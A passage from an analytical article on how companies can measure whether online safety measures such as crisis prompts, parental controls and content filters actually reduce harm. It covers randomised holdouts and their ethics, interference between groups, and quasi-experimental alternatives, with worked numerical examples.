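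Companies keep launching measures that they could test this way. OpenAI announced several in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, including some that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. These resemble Twitter's prompt and could technically be tested with Twitter's design. But they address a kind of harm that Meta exempts from its holdouts, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to compare two versions of the message rather than withhold it from some users.

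Regulation could give companies a reason to publish more. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to take "effective" measures against the systemic risks they create, and to pay for yearly independent audits. But the Act does not require a control group, so a company could offer an auditor a falling harm rate from its own logs as evidence that a measure worked.

### Is it wrong to withhold protection?

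The simplest objection is that a company should not stand by while someone comes to harm. This objection is strongest for a triggered measure. To keep a would-have-triggered log, the company has to identify a person who seems to be in danger, record the fact, and deliberately withhold the new measure. Having a helpline prompt ready and holding it back from someone the detector has just flagged is harder to defend than not having invented one yet.

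The held-out users also have not agreed to take part, whereas patients in a drug trial usually know they may get a placebo. A line about product testing in the terms of service is poor evidence of consent, especially from a 13-year-old or somebody in a suicidal crisis.

The usual defence of withholding a safety measure is that nobody yet knows whether it helps. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is the standard justification for giving some trial patients the old treatment. People in a holdout lose something only if the measure works, and safety measures can backfire. A crisis prompt might teach people to stop mentioning suicide, and an alert might reach a parent who is the cause of the distress. The therapy simulations by Suhas and colleagues suggest that a crisis referral can interrupt the treatment a patient needs.

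A company that launches a measure for everybody is also experimenting on people without their consent, and it will not find out what effect the measure had. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that organisations able to randomise are often ethically obliged to do so, to learn the effects of what they impose on people.

How much each side's argument weighs depends partly on numbers. Suppose a harm affects 0.15% of users a week, and a company with 100 million users launches a new measure for all but 145,000 of them. If the measure prevents a fifth of harms, a week in the holdout costs

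```
145,000 × 0.15% × 1/5 ≈ 44 harms
```

If the measure instead raises harm by a fifth, it causes about 30,000 extra harms in the same week and every week after that until someone notices. A holdout of this size would detect the rise about 80% of the time. Even if detection led the company to withdraw the measure only one week sooner, the holdout would on average prevent more harm than it caused, as long as the chance of such a rise was above about 1 in 550.

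This calculation shows that refusing to test is not automatically the cautious choice, though it assumes that the company would withdraw a measure that did badly. It will not persuade someone who thinks the company owes protection to each person it has flagged, whatever the total.

Equipoise, however, requires honest uncertainty about whether the measure reduces harm. A company that tells parents a control will keep their children safe cannot easily tell an ethics board that it does not know whether the control works. TikTok may well have been unsure how the safer feed would affect engagement, but that is not a reason to withhold it from users.

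### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

In 2019, Meyer and colleagues tested whether the public dislikes experiments, using 16 studies with 5,873 participants. As Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* explains, each participant read about a leader who imposed one policy on everyone, imposed another policy on everyone, or ran an experiment to compare the two, and then rated how appropriate the decision was. People often approved of either policy but disapproved of the experiment. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, this happened even when there was no reason to prefer one policy to the other.

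Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) replied in *Experimentation Aversion* that the analysis had a statistical problem, and that correcting it made the effect disappear in all seven scenarios they tested. In their own work, people disliked an experiment no more than the worse of its two policies.

Averages could mislead here. Suppose 30% of people object to policy A and a different 30% object to policy B. Each policy has 70% approval, but 60% of people will object to part of an experiment that includes both, even if nobody objects to experiments as such.

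To settle the matter, a researcher needs to know what the same person thinks of both policies and of the experiment. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, concluded that people do sometimes object to an experiment while approving of everything it compares. So some aversion to experiments seems real, though Dietvorst and colleagues give good reason to think the first study exaggerated it.

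None of this explains away the anger at TikTok, because people had no particular reason to rank the two policies in the scenarios, whereas TikTok compared a feed with a version it had designed to be safer. Anyone who would object to giving everybody the old feed can consistently object to giving it to 15 million people.

### Making a holdout less costly

Several designs reduce what held-out users lose, and each gives up some information in return.

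A short delay, as in Meta's holdouts, suits posts and parental controls. It is much less suitable for a crisis prompt, because the hours after someone triggers the detector may be the most dangerous. For a crisis prompt, the company can exempt the most severe cases from the holdout. If the prompt normally appears at a risk score of 0.80, the company could always show it to everyone above 0.95 and randomise only people between the two scores. It would not learn how the prompt affects the people it most wants to help, but they would all receive it, and the company would still learn how it affects a large group.

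A company can also compare the new measure with the existing one, for example a redesigned crisis prompt with the current one. Nobody gets less than they had before. However, the company learns only which version is better, and the difference between two decent prompts is likely to be small, so the test needs more users.

A company can also test measures on recruited participants before it withholds any on its platform. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022), in *Battling the Coronavirus ‘Infodemic’ Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, ran a staged experiment on Facebook Messenger with about 15,000 people to find measures that would make them less willing to share misinformation without making them less willing to share facts. A study like this can rule out weak measures cheaply, but what people intend to share only roughly predicts what they do share.

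When a safety measure has to be launched gradually anyway, the company can randomise the order in which users receive it. For example, it could divide users into four random groups and add one group a week.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New measure | New measure | New measure | New measure |
| B | Waiting | New measure | New measure | New measure |
| C | Waiting | Waiting | New measure | New measure |
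| D | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | New measure |

In each of the first three weeks, the analyst compares the groups that have the measure with those still waiting, which avoids the problems of comparing one week with another. Making some users wait is easiest to justify when there isn't enough capacity to serve everyone at once. For example, OpenAI's trusted contact alerts depend on human reviewers. If there were too few reviewers at launch, a lottery would be a fair way to decide who gets the alerts first.

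A phased launch is less attractive if the company could have launched for everyone in week 1. The groups wait a total of six group-weeks, whereas holding out one group for three weeks would require only three group-weeks of waiting and would be almost as precise. A phased launch also can't detect effects that take months to appear, because no group is left for comparison after week 3.

Stopping rules limit harm by ending a test early if the answer becomes clear. The company decides in advance when it will look at the results and what would make it end the test, and ideally someone outside the product team makes the decision. It cannot just stop at the first statistically significant difference, because if an analyst checks five times at the usual 5% threshold each time, a measure that does nothing will appear to have an effect about 14% of the time.

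A common solution is to require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a difference of three standard errors. If the company expects 390 harms in the holdout over the full test, it would expect about 195 by the halfway point. With equal groups, it would stop early for success if the group with the measure had about 140 or fewer. It could require less evidence to stop if the measure seemed to be doing harm. With very rare harms, though, there may be too few events for any sensible rule to end the test early.

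Finally, a factorial test can measure several stacked safeguards at once. The company randomises each safeguard separately, so every combination occurs. Three separate tests with 260,000 users in each group would need 1.56 million users, but a factorial test can estimate each safeguard's average effect with about 520,000 in total, because every user contributes to all three comparisons. Measuring how much one safeguard's effect depends on another needs about four times as many users as measuring an average effect of the same size.

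Randomising everything would leave some users with no safeguards at all, but often the company doesn't need that group. Suppose these are the shares of risky requests that get a harmful reply:

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Safer model | 0.9% | 1% |
| Old model | 1% | 10% |

The filter prevents an average of 4.55 harmful replies per 100 requests across both models, but only 0.1 with the safer model. The average therefore overstates the filter's value to a company that has already switched to the safer model. To decide whether to keep the filter, that company needs only the top row, where everyone has at least one safeguard.

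## Where a randomised holdout gives the wrong answer

A holdout compares a safety measure with whatever the control group gets during the test. If the company changes that partway through, the result may not apply at other times. This happened in an experiment on Facebook around the 2020 US election.

### A control group that changed

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The control group kept Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), they reported that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, so the algorithm seemed to be reducing users' exposure to misinformation.

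Facebook introduced 63 emergency measures during the experiment to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. For part of the study, the control group therefore saw less of this news than usual. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the 2023 paper had not reported these measures.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated how much difference this made using a year of data on which news articles Facebook users viewed. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than at other times.

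This 24% is itself a before-and-after estimate, not a comparison of users with and without the emergency measures. People also read different news after an election. Suppose untrustworthy sources normally get 100 of every 1,000 news views. If interest in the results raises views of trustworthy news by 35% and nothing else changes, the untrustworthy share falls from 10% to 7.6%, a 24% drop that the algorithm did not cause. The estimate could also understate the measures' effect, because, as Bagchi and colleagues note, election misinformation may have surged.

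If the 24% is right, a rough calculation shows how much it matters. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed to 100, so that the share in the ranked feed was 59.1. The emergency measures could have affected about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Let R be the share in the ranked feed without them:

```
59.1 = R × (40/91 + 51/91 × 0.76)
R    ≈ 68
```

Without the emergency measures, the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less. This assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed.

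Guess and colleagues had partly answered the objection in advance by acknowledging in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, which validly compared the chronological feed with the feed people had at the time. It is a weaker defence of general conclusions about Facebook's algorithm, because readers could not allow for changes the paper didn't mention.

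A company testing a crisis prompt could easily have the same problem. If another team launches a safer model for everyone halfway through the test, the prompt may seem to achieve little because the model is already preventing much of the harm. The company should record every change that reaches the control group and estimate the prompt's effect separately before and after each large change.

### Less misinformation, same beliefs

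A second experiment, run on Facebook and Instagram over the same three months, tested something closer to a content filter. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts from some users' feeds if the source had repeatedly published misinformation. This reduced exposure to those sources in the feed by about 70% but had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among users who had previously seen the most of this content.

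A company that reported only the 70% would seem to have prevented a lot of harm. If the company was worried about people believing false claims, the experiment gives no sign that it prevented any of that harm. For other content, such as a video of a killing, seeing it may itself be the harm, and in that case a fall in exposure is much better evidence that harm was prevented.

Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, describes several limits of the experiment in an article republished by UTS, an Australian university. The nearly 16,000 participants were all volunteers. The filter removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical participant saw on Facebook each day. The emergency measures had also cleaned up both groups' feeds, so the experiment tested the effect of additional filtering. The filter covered only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught sharing falsehoods at least twice, so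 participants could still see falsehoods from other sources.

Figures in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) suggest an even smaller change. Participants' average daily views of content from these sources on Facebook fell by only 54%, from 5.6 to 2.6, presumably because people also came across the sources outside their feeds.

Because the change was so small, the experiment is weak evidence that misinformation is harmless, but it is good evidence that a filter can greatly reduce exposure to misinformation without changing anyone's mind within three months.

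### When the two groups affect each other

Holdouts also go wrong when one person's assignment changes another person's outcome, which is called interference. For example, each user of a platform might see 10 abusive posts a week, all written by other users. The company tests a prompt that halves the number of abusive posts people write. It gives the prompt to a random half of users and counts how many abusive posts each user sees.

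| Who has the prompt | Abusive posts seen by users with it | Abusive posts seen by users without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 |
| A random half | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Everybody | 5 | – |

During the test, both groups read posts by a mixture of prompted and unprompted people, so both see 7.5 abusive posts. The company finds no difference and concludes that the prompt doesn't work, even though launching it for everybody would halve the abuse people see.

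Counting the posts people write would help, but could still understate the effect if seeing abuse leads people to write more of it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) found that hiding toxic posts from people made their own posts and comments 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. Held-out users who see less abuse because of other people's prompts would probably write less of it too, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

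Interference makes a measure look less effective when held-out users share its benefits, and more effective when the groups compete for a limited resource. *Network experimentation at scale* gives the example of a food delivery service that tests a feature to make people order faster. Users with the feature take more of the drivers, the control group waits longer, and the feature looks better than it is. A chatbot company could have this problem if the same reviewers handle alerts from both groups. A new detector that sends them more alerts about protected users would delay help for users in the holdout.

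Posts also compete for views. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes an experiment in which posts given a new treatment got 56% of views, more than their share under random assignment, and control posts got the other 44%. Similarly, in a holdout like Meta's, the few rule-breaking posts left up compete mostly with harmless ones. If the platform stopped removing rule-breaking posts altogether, they would compete with one another, and each might get fewer views than the holdout suggests.

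### Randomising clusters and regions

A company can reduce interference by randomising whole clusters of people who interact. In the example with the prompt, suppose the company finds clusters of users who get 80% of the posts they see from one another, and gives the prompt to half the clusters.

```
clusters with the prompt:     8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.75 = 5.5 abusive posts seen
clusters without the prompt:  8 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.75 = 9.5 abusive posts seen
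```

The difference is now 4 posts, much closer to the true effect of 5. In general, if people affect one another only through the posts they see, the share of this effect that the test recovers about equals the share of those posts that come from within the cluster.

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, tested whether changes to its video ranking and sharing menu would get people to share more. Kuaishou tested the same changes in two ways at once. Sharing rose by 7.8% when it randomised individual users and by 26.6% when it randomised clusters of users. People who receive a shared video tend to share something back, so the control group in the first test also started sharing more, which made the measured effect smaller.

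Even the larger figure may be too low. Only 44.7% of all shares on Kuaishou stayed within a cluster, and most of the rest probably went to people outside the test, which covered 2% of users. Kuaishou was trying to increase sharing, but a safety measure that limits the sharing of inflammatory posts would affect other users in much the same way.

The cost is precision. People in a cluster resemble one another and experience the same events, so 5,000 people in one cluster provide less information than 5,000 unrelated people. If each cluster has m members and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the number of users needed increases by a factor of

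```
1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Kuaishou's clusters had about 5,000 members on average. At that size, even a within-cluster correlation of 0.001 multiplies the required sample by about 6. A test that needs 260,000 people in each group when it randomises individuals would need about 1.6 million when it randomises clusters. Uneven cluster sizes increase the required sample further, and Kuaishou's largest cluster had almost 250,000 members.

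Adjusting for past behaviour can recover some of the lost precision. For one measure of user retention, it reduced the variance by 94% and narrowed the 95% confidence interval from [−0.32%, 0.66%] to [0.001%, 0.24%]. The gain would be much smaller for rare injuries.

Randomising regions can also capture contacts that the platform can't see. Teenagers at the same school might tell each other how to get around a parental control, for example, even if they never message each other there. But there are few regions to randomise. eBay had 210 American media markets, and a chatbot company in a small country might have ten or twenty.

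Clustering isn't always worthwhile, because the noise it adds can outweigh the bias it removes. Facebook's system, described in *Network experimentation at scale*, by default randomises some people individually and others in clusters within the same experiment. If the two estimates clearly differ, there is interference; otherwise, the company may do better with individual randomisation. For a crisis prompt in a private conversation with a chatbot, individual randomisation is probably good enough.

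### Benefits outside the test

A safety measure can also help people in neither the treatment group nor the holdout. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, tested video messages on 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. They randomised 4,253 clusters, then switched each person's assignment with 18% probability, so that some held-out users had many contacts eligible for the messages and others had few.

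The number of hate posts fell by 2.5% among everyone assigned to receive messages. Only 45.8% of them received one, so the estimated reduction among those who did is about 5.5%. Having more contacts in the assigned group made no detectable difference to held-out users, but participants rarely reposted one another.

Jahani and colleagues also followed 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts participants had often reposted. For every extra percentage point of an account's audience assigned to the messages, reposts of its hate content fell by 2.9% among participants and by 2.1% among non-participants. The drop among non-participants is just short of statistical significance. If it is real, a comparison between the test group and the holdout leaves out part of the benefit.

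It is less clear that the messages made people less hateful. Participants assigned to receive them posted 4.6% less overall, so they may simply have spent less time on X.

### Can an experiment on individuals measure effects on society?

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that experiments on individuals cannot reliably measure effects on a whole society, such as polarisation. It compares social media to a power grid. If an experimenter raises demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If the experimenter raises demand at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations in the control group. Both groups have the same outcome in each case, so the experimenter could wrongly conclude that demand has no effect on blackouts.

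This is a strong objection to using the Facebook experiments to decide whether social media polarises a country, but it applies much less to testing whether a helpline message helps someone through a crisis. Going back to comparing exposed and unexposed users in the logs wouldn't solve the problem, because those comparisons suffer from interference as well as selection bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining experiments with observational evidence and with models of how behaviour spreads.

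### When harm moves elsewhere

A holdout can correctly measure the fall in harm on one platform and still overstate how much safer people are, because they may encounter the harm elsewhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues could check for this because they worked independently of the platforms. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their activity. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them.

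These people saw text on the three platforms that was, on average, 73% less toxic than what the control group saw. They spent 9% less time on Facebook, but 22% more time (1.8 minutes a day) on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing. Much of the increase was on social media sites such as Reddit. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) reports the same experiment in *Essays on Economics of Media* and treats this as partial substitution. Similarly, the users whom Guess and colleagues gave a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, according to Tech Policy Press.

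How much this matters depends on where people were seeing toxic posts before the filter. Suppose that the number they see elsewhere rises in proportion to the time they spend there. If someone was seeing 100 a month on the filtered platforms and 20 elsewhere, the filter reduces the total from 120 to about 51, a fall of 57%, so most of the benefit remains. If they were seeing 300 elsewhere, the total falls from 400 to 393, or by 2%.

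A platform can't do this calculation from its own logs. It could recruit volunteers to install an extension that records what they see across several sites, as this experiment did, but people who agree to that may not be typical. These participants were heavy desktop users, and most came through ads on Twitter.

The platform would, however, notice the lost business, since people in the group with hidden posts saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw more toxic posts were more likely to click through to the comments, but there was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again. A company that judged the filter by engagement could drop it even if users were better off with it.

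### Tests that end too soon

The effect of a safety measure can change after the test ends. Suppose a crisis prompt reduces harm by 20% in its first month, but the effect then halves every month as people get used to it. A one-month test would show a 20% reduction, although the average over the first year would be only about 3%.

Short tests can also miss benefits that take time to appear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-term smokers who stop for two weeks. They are likely to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week experiment could make smoking look good for people. In the Nigerian study, about 75% of the fall in hate posts persisted for four months after the messages stopped. The researchers could see this only because they kept counting posts after the campaign ended.

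Sometimes a company tests a measure after launch by taking it away from a random group. This estimates the effect of losing the measure, which may be much smaller than the effect of never having had it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that people who stop using a language app for a week will still speak the language. Likewise, a parent who has used a parental control for a year may have learned what to look out for, and may keep watching for it after the control is removed.

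### Adversaries who wait for the launch

A small test can overstate a measure's effect because people who cause harm on purpose may not react until the measure is launched widely. If a company tests a scam filter on 1% of its users and it blocks 80% of scam messages, the scammers lose less than 1% of their audience and may not notice. When the company launches the filter for everyone, they lose 80% of their audience and have a good reason to rewrite their messages. If the filter then catches only 30% of the new messages, the test result, though accurate for the old ones, greatly overstates what the launch achieves. The same could happen with a chatbot's safeguards, since few people will look for a way around a filter that affects hardly anyone.

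Scammers might also give up, in which case the test would have understated the benefit. Keeping a small holdout after launch would show that the filter now blocks 30% of messages instead of 80%, but not how many scammers had given up, because held-out users would also receive fewer scams.

Ordinary users adapt as well. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking systems which posts spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand readers gives writers almost no reason to change what they post. Clementson also cites a later experiment on X in which the ranked feed shifted some political opinions, so the lack of an effect at Facebook in 2020 may not hold for other platforms or years.

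### Harm that the logs never record

Randomisation makes two groups comparable, but a holdout can still give the wrong answer if some harms aren't measured. Suppose a crisis prompt prevents no harm, but a fifth of the people who see it find it annoying and move to a rival chatbot, where they come to harm just as often as before. The company doesn't log those harms, so even with a perfect holdout, it will record about 20% fewer harms in the group with the prompt.

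The obvious solution is to ask people how they are, because a platform's logs contain nothing about the mood of someone who isn't there. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people gave up one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 election, while a control group gave it up for only the first week. People who stayed off Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of self-reported happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations.

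A safety measure can affect who answers a survey about harm. If a crisis prompt makes distressed users less willing to reply to the company's questions, respondents in the group given the prompt will seem happier than respondents in the holdout. The company should at least compare the two groups' response rates. It can also keep contacting a random sample of the people who didn't reply, including those who have stopped using the product.

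## Estimating the effect when nobody can be held out

Sometimes a company can't withhold a safety measure from anyone because the law requires the measure, the harm is too serious, or the company launched it for everyone long ago. The company can still estimate the effect by randomising something other than the measure, or by finding people who missed the measure for reasons that have little to do with their risk. Each of these designs relies on an assumption that a randomised holdout doesn't need, and some of these assumptions are much more plausible than others.

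### Reminding a random half

A company can run a randomised encouragement design while keeping a parental control available to every family. It chooses half of the families at random and sends them a reminder that the control exists.

In an invented example, a million families get a reminder and another million don't. Of the families who get the reminder, 25% use the control, compared with 10% of those who don't.

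| Type of family | Families in each group | Harms if not reminded | Harms if reminded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it on anyway | 100,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Switch it on only if reminded | 150,000 | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Never switch it on | 750,000 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 12,500 | 12,350 |

The company can't tell which type each family is, but random assignment makes the mixture the same in both groups. Families that always or never use the control do the same thing either way, so the whole difference in harm comes from the families that the reminder persuades:

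```
difference in harm rates = share persuaded × effect on persuaded families

effect on persuaded families = (1.235% − 1.250%) / (25% − 10%)
                             = −0.015 / 0.15
                             = −0.10 points
```

The company can also work out how often these families would have come to harm without the control. In the group without a reminder, 900,000 families leave the control off and suffer 12,000 harms. In the group with a reminder, 750,000 leave it off and suffer 10,500. The extra 150,000 families therefore account for 1,500 harms, a rate of 1%. The control reduces that rate by a tenth, to 0.9%.

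As with non-compliance in a holdout, the calculation assumes that the reminder never discourages a family from using the control, and that it affects harm only by getting families to use it. The second assumption matters a great deal here because the formula magnifies any other effect the reminder has on harm. If the reminder also makes the 750,000 reluctant families a little more watchful and lowers their harm rate by 0.01 points, the estimated effect of the control changes from −0.10 to −0.15 points.

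The estimate covers only families that the reminder persuades to switch the control on. These are the right families to study if the company is deciding whether to advertise the control more. But we can infer little from it about parents who never switch the control on, or about those who had done so before the reminder and may have had the most reason to.

An encouragement design also needs many users. Detecting the effect in this example would require about 8.6 million families in each group, 44 times as many as would be needed if the reminder persuaded everyone. The design suits opt-in measures with large audiences, such as ChatGPT's trusted contacts, which OpenAI could suggest to a random group of adults. It can't be used for a crisis prompt that appears automatically, because users don't choose whether to see it.

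### Just above and just below the cut-off

When a risk score triggers a prompt automatically, the company can compare people on either side of the cut-off, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. This requires each user's score, the cut-off, and the same record of harm on both sides.

Simply comparing the two sides of the cut-off can still mislead, because people with higher scores are at higher risk. Suppose the cut-off is 0.80 and the prompt reduces harm by a fifth.

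| Risk score | Harm without the prompt | Harm with the prompt | What the company observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 3.5% | – | 3.5% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

We can estimate the prompt's effect at the cut-off of 0.80 by fitting a line to the harm rate on each side and extending both lines to that point. The line from below the cut-off reaches 4.0% and the line from above reaches 3.2%, so the effect there is 0.8 percentage points. Comparing the observed rates directly would miss this effect because they are almost the same.

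Comparing harm rates just above and just below the 0.80 cut-off assumes that, without the prompt, the harm rate would have changed smoothly at that point. The assumption fails if the company uses the same cut-off to send conversations to a safer model, since the gap would then combine the effects of both measures. It also fails if users learn to keep their messages just below the cut-off, which unusually many scores at 0.79 would suggest.

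Someone who scores 0.79 on Monday may score 0.83 on Wednesday and then see the prompt. The analyst should therefore classify people by their first score near the cut-off and, as with encouragement, divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure. If everyone just above the cut-off sees the prompt and 30% of those just below see it later, the observed difference in outcomes is about 70% of the effect.

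The result covers only borderline cases, which are the ones that matter if the company is considering a slightly lower cut-off. Fitting the two lines makes the estimate less precise, so in this example the company would need about 38,000 people in each band, compared with about 9,400 in each group of an experiment at the same level of risk.

### Launching in some countries first

Companies often launch a measure in one country before another because of local laws or languages. An analyst can compare the change in harm where the measure launched with the change elsewhere:

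```
effect = change in the harm rate where the measure launched
       − change over the same months where it did not
```

Difference-in-differences compares the change in harm in the country where the measure launched with the change in a country where it didn't. If harm falls from 0.20% to 0.15% in the launch country and from 0.18% to 0.16% in the other, the estimate is −0.05 − (−0.02), or −0.03 percentage points. It is an estimate of the average effect across everyone in the launch country, whether or not they saw the measure. The method improves on a simple before-and-after comparison because it removes changes that affect both countries equally. For example, if the company introduces a stricter detector in both countries and this raises both logged rates by the same amount, the increase cancels out.

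The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the measure the harm rate would have changed by the same number of points in both countries. This is unlikely if the company launched first in the country where harm had just spiked, because harm there would probably have fallen anyway (regression to the mean).

Parallel trends can also fail when the countries start at different levels. Suppose harm falls by 20% everywhere because a school term ends. Harm drops by 0.04 percentage points in a country that started at 0.20%, and by 0.02 in one that started at 0.10%. If the first country had the measure, the measure appears to have reduced harm by 0.02 percentage points even though it did nothing. Comparing percentage changes would fix this example but could be the wrong choice in another case.

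Analysts usually check whether the two rates moved together before the launch. If they did so for a long time, the comparison is more credible, though something else could still have affected one country's rate during the launch month.

Staggered launches can also make a helpful measure look harmful. Suppose country A gets a measure in January and country B in July. By December the measure has lowered harm in B by 0.02 points, while its effect in A has grown since June from 0.02 points to 0.05. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B sees harm fall by 0.02 points in B and 0.03 in A, and wrongly concludes that the measure raised harm. A standard regression on staggered launches can include comparisons like this without the analyst noticing. The analyst should compare B only with countries that don't have the measure yet. If the company randomises the order of the launch, parallel trends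 hold on average.

### Where adjustment worked

Without a reminder, cut-off or staggered launch to use, the company can only adjust for recorded differences between exposed and unexposed users. This adjustment did badly in the comparison with 663 Facebook experiments, but has done much better elsewhere.

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether people share a link because a friend shared it. Facebook had randomly hidden some friends' links from users' feeds, so the true effect could be measured. People who would have seen a friend's link shared it 0.130% of the time if it appeared and 0.019% if Facebook hid it, so seeing it made them 6.8 times as likely to share. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with ordinary users who had not seen the link, and tried to estimate the same ratio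 with propensity scores.

| What the analyst adjusts for | Estimated increase in sharing | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 times | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.5 times | 231% |
| Those, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.9 times | 31% |
| Everything, including past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times | under 10% |

The last estimate was statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Most of the improvement came from one variable, how often someone had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. People tend to have friends with similar interests, and this variable measures the relevant interest directly.

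For websites that few people had shared before, every estimate remained badly biased because the log contained almost no relevant history. Many safety problems also leave little relevant history. A chatbot company might adjust quite well for a user's tendency to write abusive messages, which shows up week after week. It would do worse with a first suicidal crisis, since the user's earlier conversations may have been about unrelated things, such as homework.

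Medicine provides a second encouraging case. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2023) describes the RCT-DUPLICATE project, which used American insurance records to imitate 32 drug trials. The estimates from the records had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely with these records, and 0.53 for the other 16. The team made this split after the main analysis, so it may somewhat exaggerate the difference, but the difference makes sense. For example, insurance records contain little detail about drugs given in hospital, so they are a poor guide to a trial in which treatment began there.

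The project also avoided much of the usual selection bias by comparing, where possible, people starting one drug with people starting another for the same condition, rather than with people who took nothing. Both groups had seen a doctor and agreed to treatment. A chatbot company could similarly compare families who switched on a parental control with families who switched on a different safety feature in the same month. Both sets of parents would have cared enough to change a safety setting. However, the comparison would show only which feature worked better, and parents might still choose between them for reasons related to risk.

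### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many holdouts can use them to correct the estimates it gets from its logs. The simplest correction is a calibration factor. In an example from Lewis and colleagues, last-touch attribution credits a campaign with 1,000 purchases, but an experiment shows that it caused 900. The advertiser can then multiply the credits of later campaigns by 0.9.

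One factor is unlikely to suit every campaign. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) train a model on past experiments, using each as one example. Each example pairs the true effect, taken from the experiment, with facts from the log: the campaign's settings, the share of people exposed, how often people in the test group bought, and how many purchases followed a click. The model learns how these facts relate to true effects, then predicts the effect of a campaign that had no holdout.

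They tested this on the 2,226 Meta results that last-click credit had predicted poorly. The model predicted the number of extra purchases or other actions per dollar spent.

| Information used | R² (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Last-click credit taken at face value | 0.19 |
| Model with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
| Adding the purchase rate | 0.46 |
| Adding last-click credit | 0.85 |
| Adding everything else | 0.88 |

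Last-click credit was a poor estimate on its own but the most useful input to the model. It exaggerated the effects of ads by a third on average and by a factor of two for travel companies, but the model could use the experimental results to correct for this. The log can be biased, as long as its bias follows a pattern that the model can learn.

The pattern also has to stay the same between the campaigns the model learns from and those it predicts. When the model learned only from 2019 campaigns, its R² for 2020 campaigns was 0.60, compared with 0.81 when it learned from other 2020 campaigns. For small advertisers, R² fell from 0.86 to 0.30 when the training data included only larger ones, although there were only 55 results for small advertisers. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects and some of the predictors came from the same users, so shared chance variation could make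 the model look more accurate than it is. They expect this to matter little because a typical experiment has millions of users.

Ad platforms now sell similar predictions. Meta launched Incremental Attribution worldwide in June 2025 and says it uses "models that predict whether a conversion is caused by an ad" (quoted in Social Media Today). According to Gordon and colleagues, it draws on a large set of past experiments, and Amazon uses the researchers' own method to calibrate its attribution. Google describes its attribution model as calibrated with "incrementality signals" on its help page *Set up Conversion Lift based on users*, but that phrase leaves the number of experiments unclear.

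These products can therefore depend on holdouts from earlier campaigns without holding anyone out of the campaign the advertiser is measuring. The prediction's accuracy depends on how closely that campaign matches the earlier ones. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, puts incrementality figures reported by platforms in its weakest class of evidence because they don't rely on an independent control group. Staff from Meta and Google sat on the task force that produced that ranking.

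### Do safety teams have enough experiments?

Judging by what companies have published, no safety team has anything close to 2,226 results. The advertising model's R² was 0.37 with 50 experiments, 0.72 with 400 and 0.81 with 1,600.

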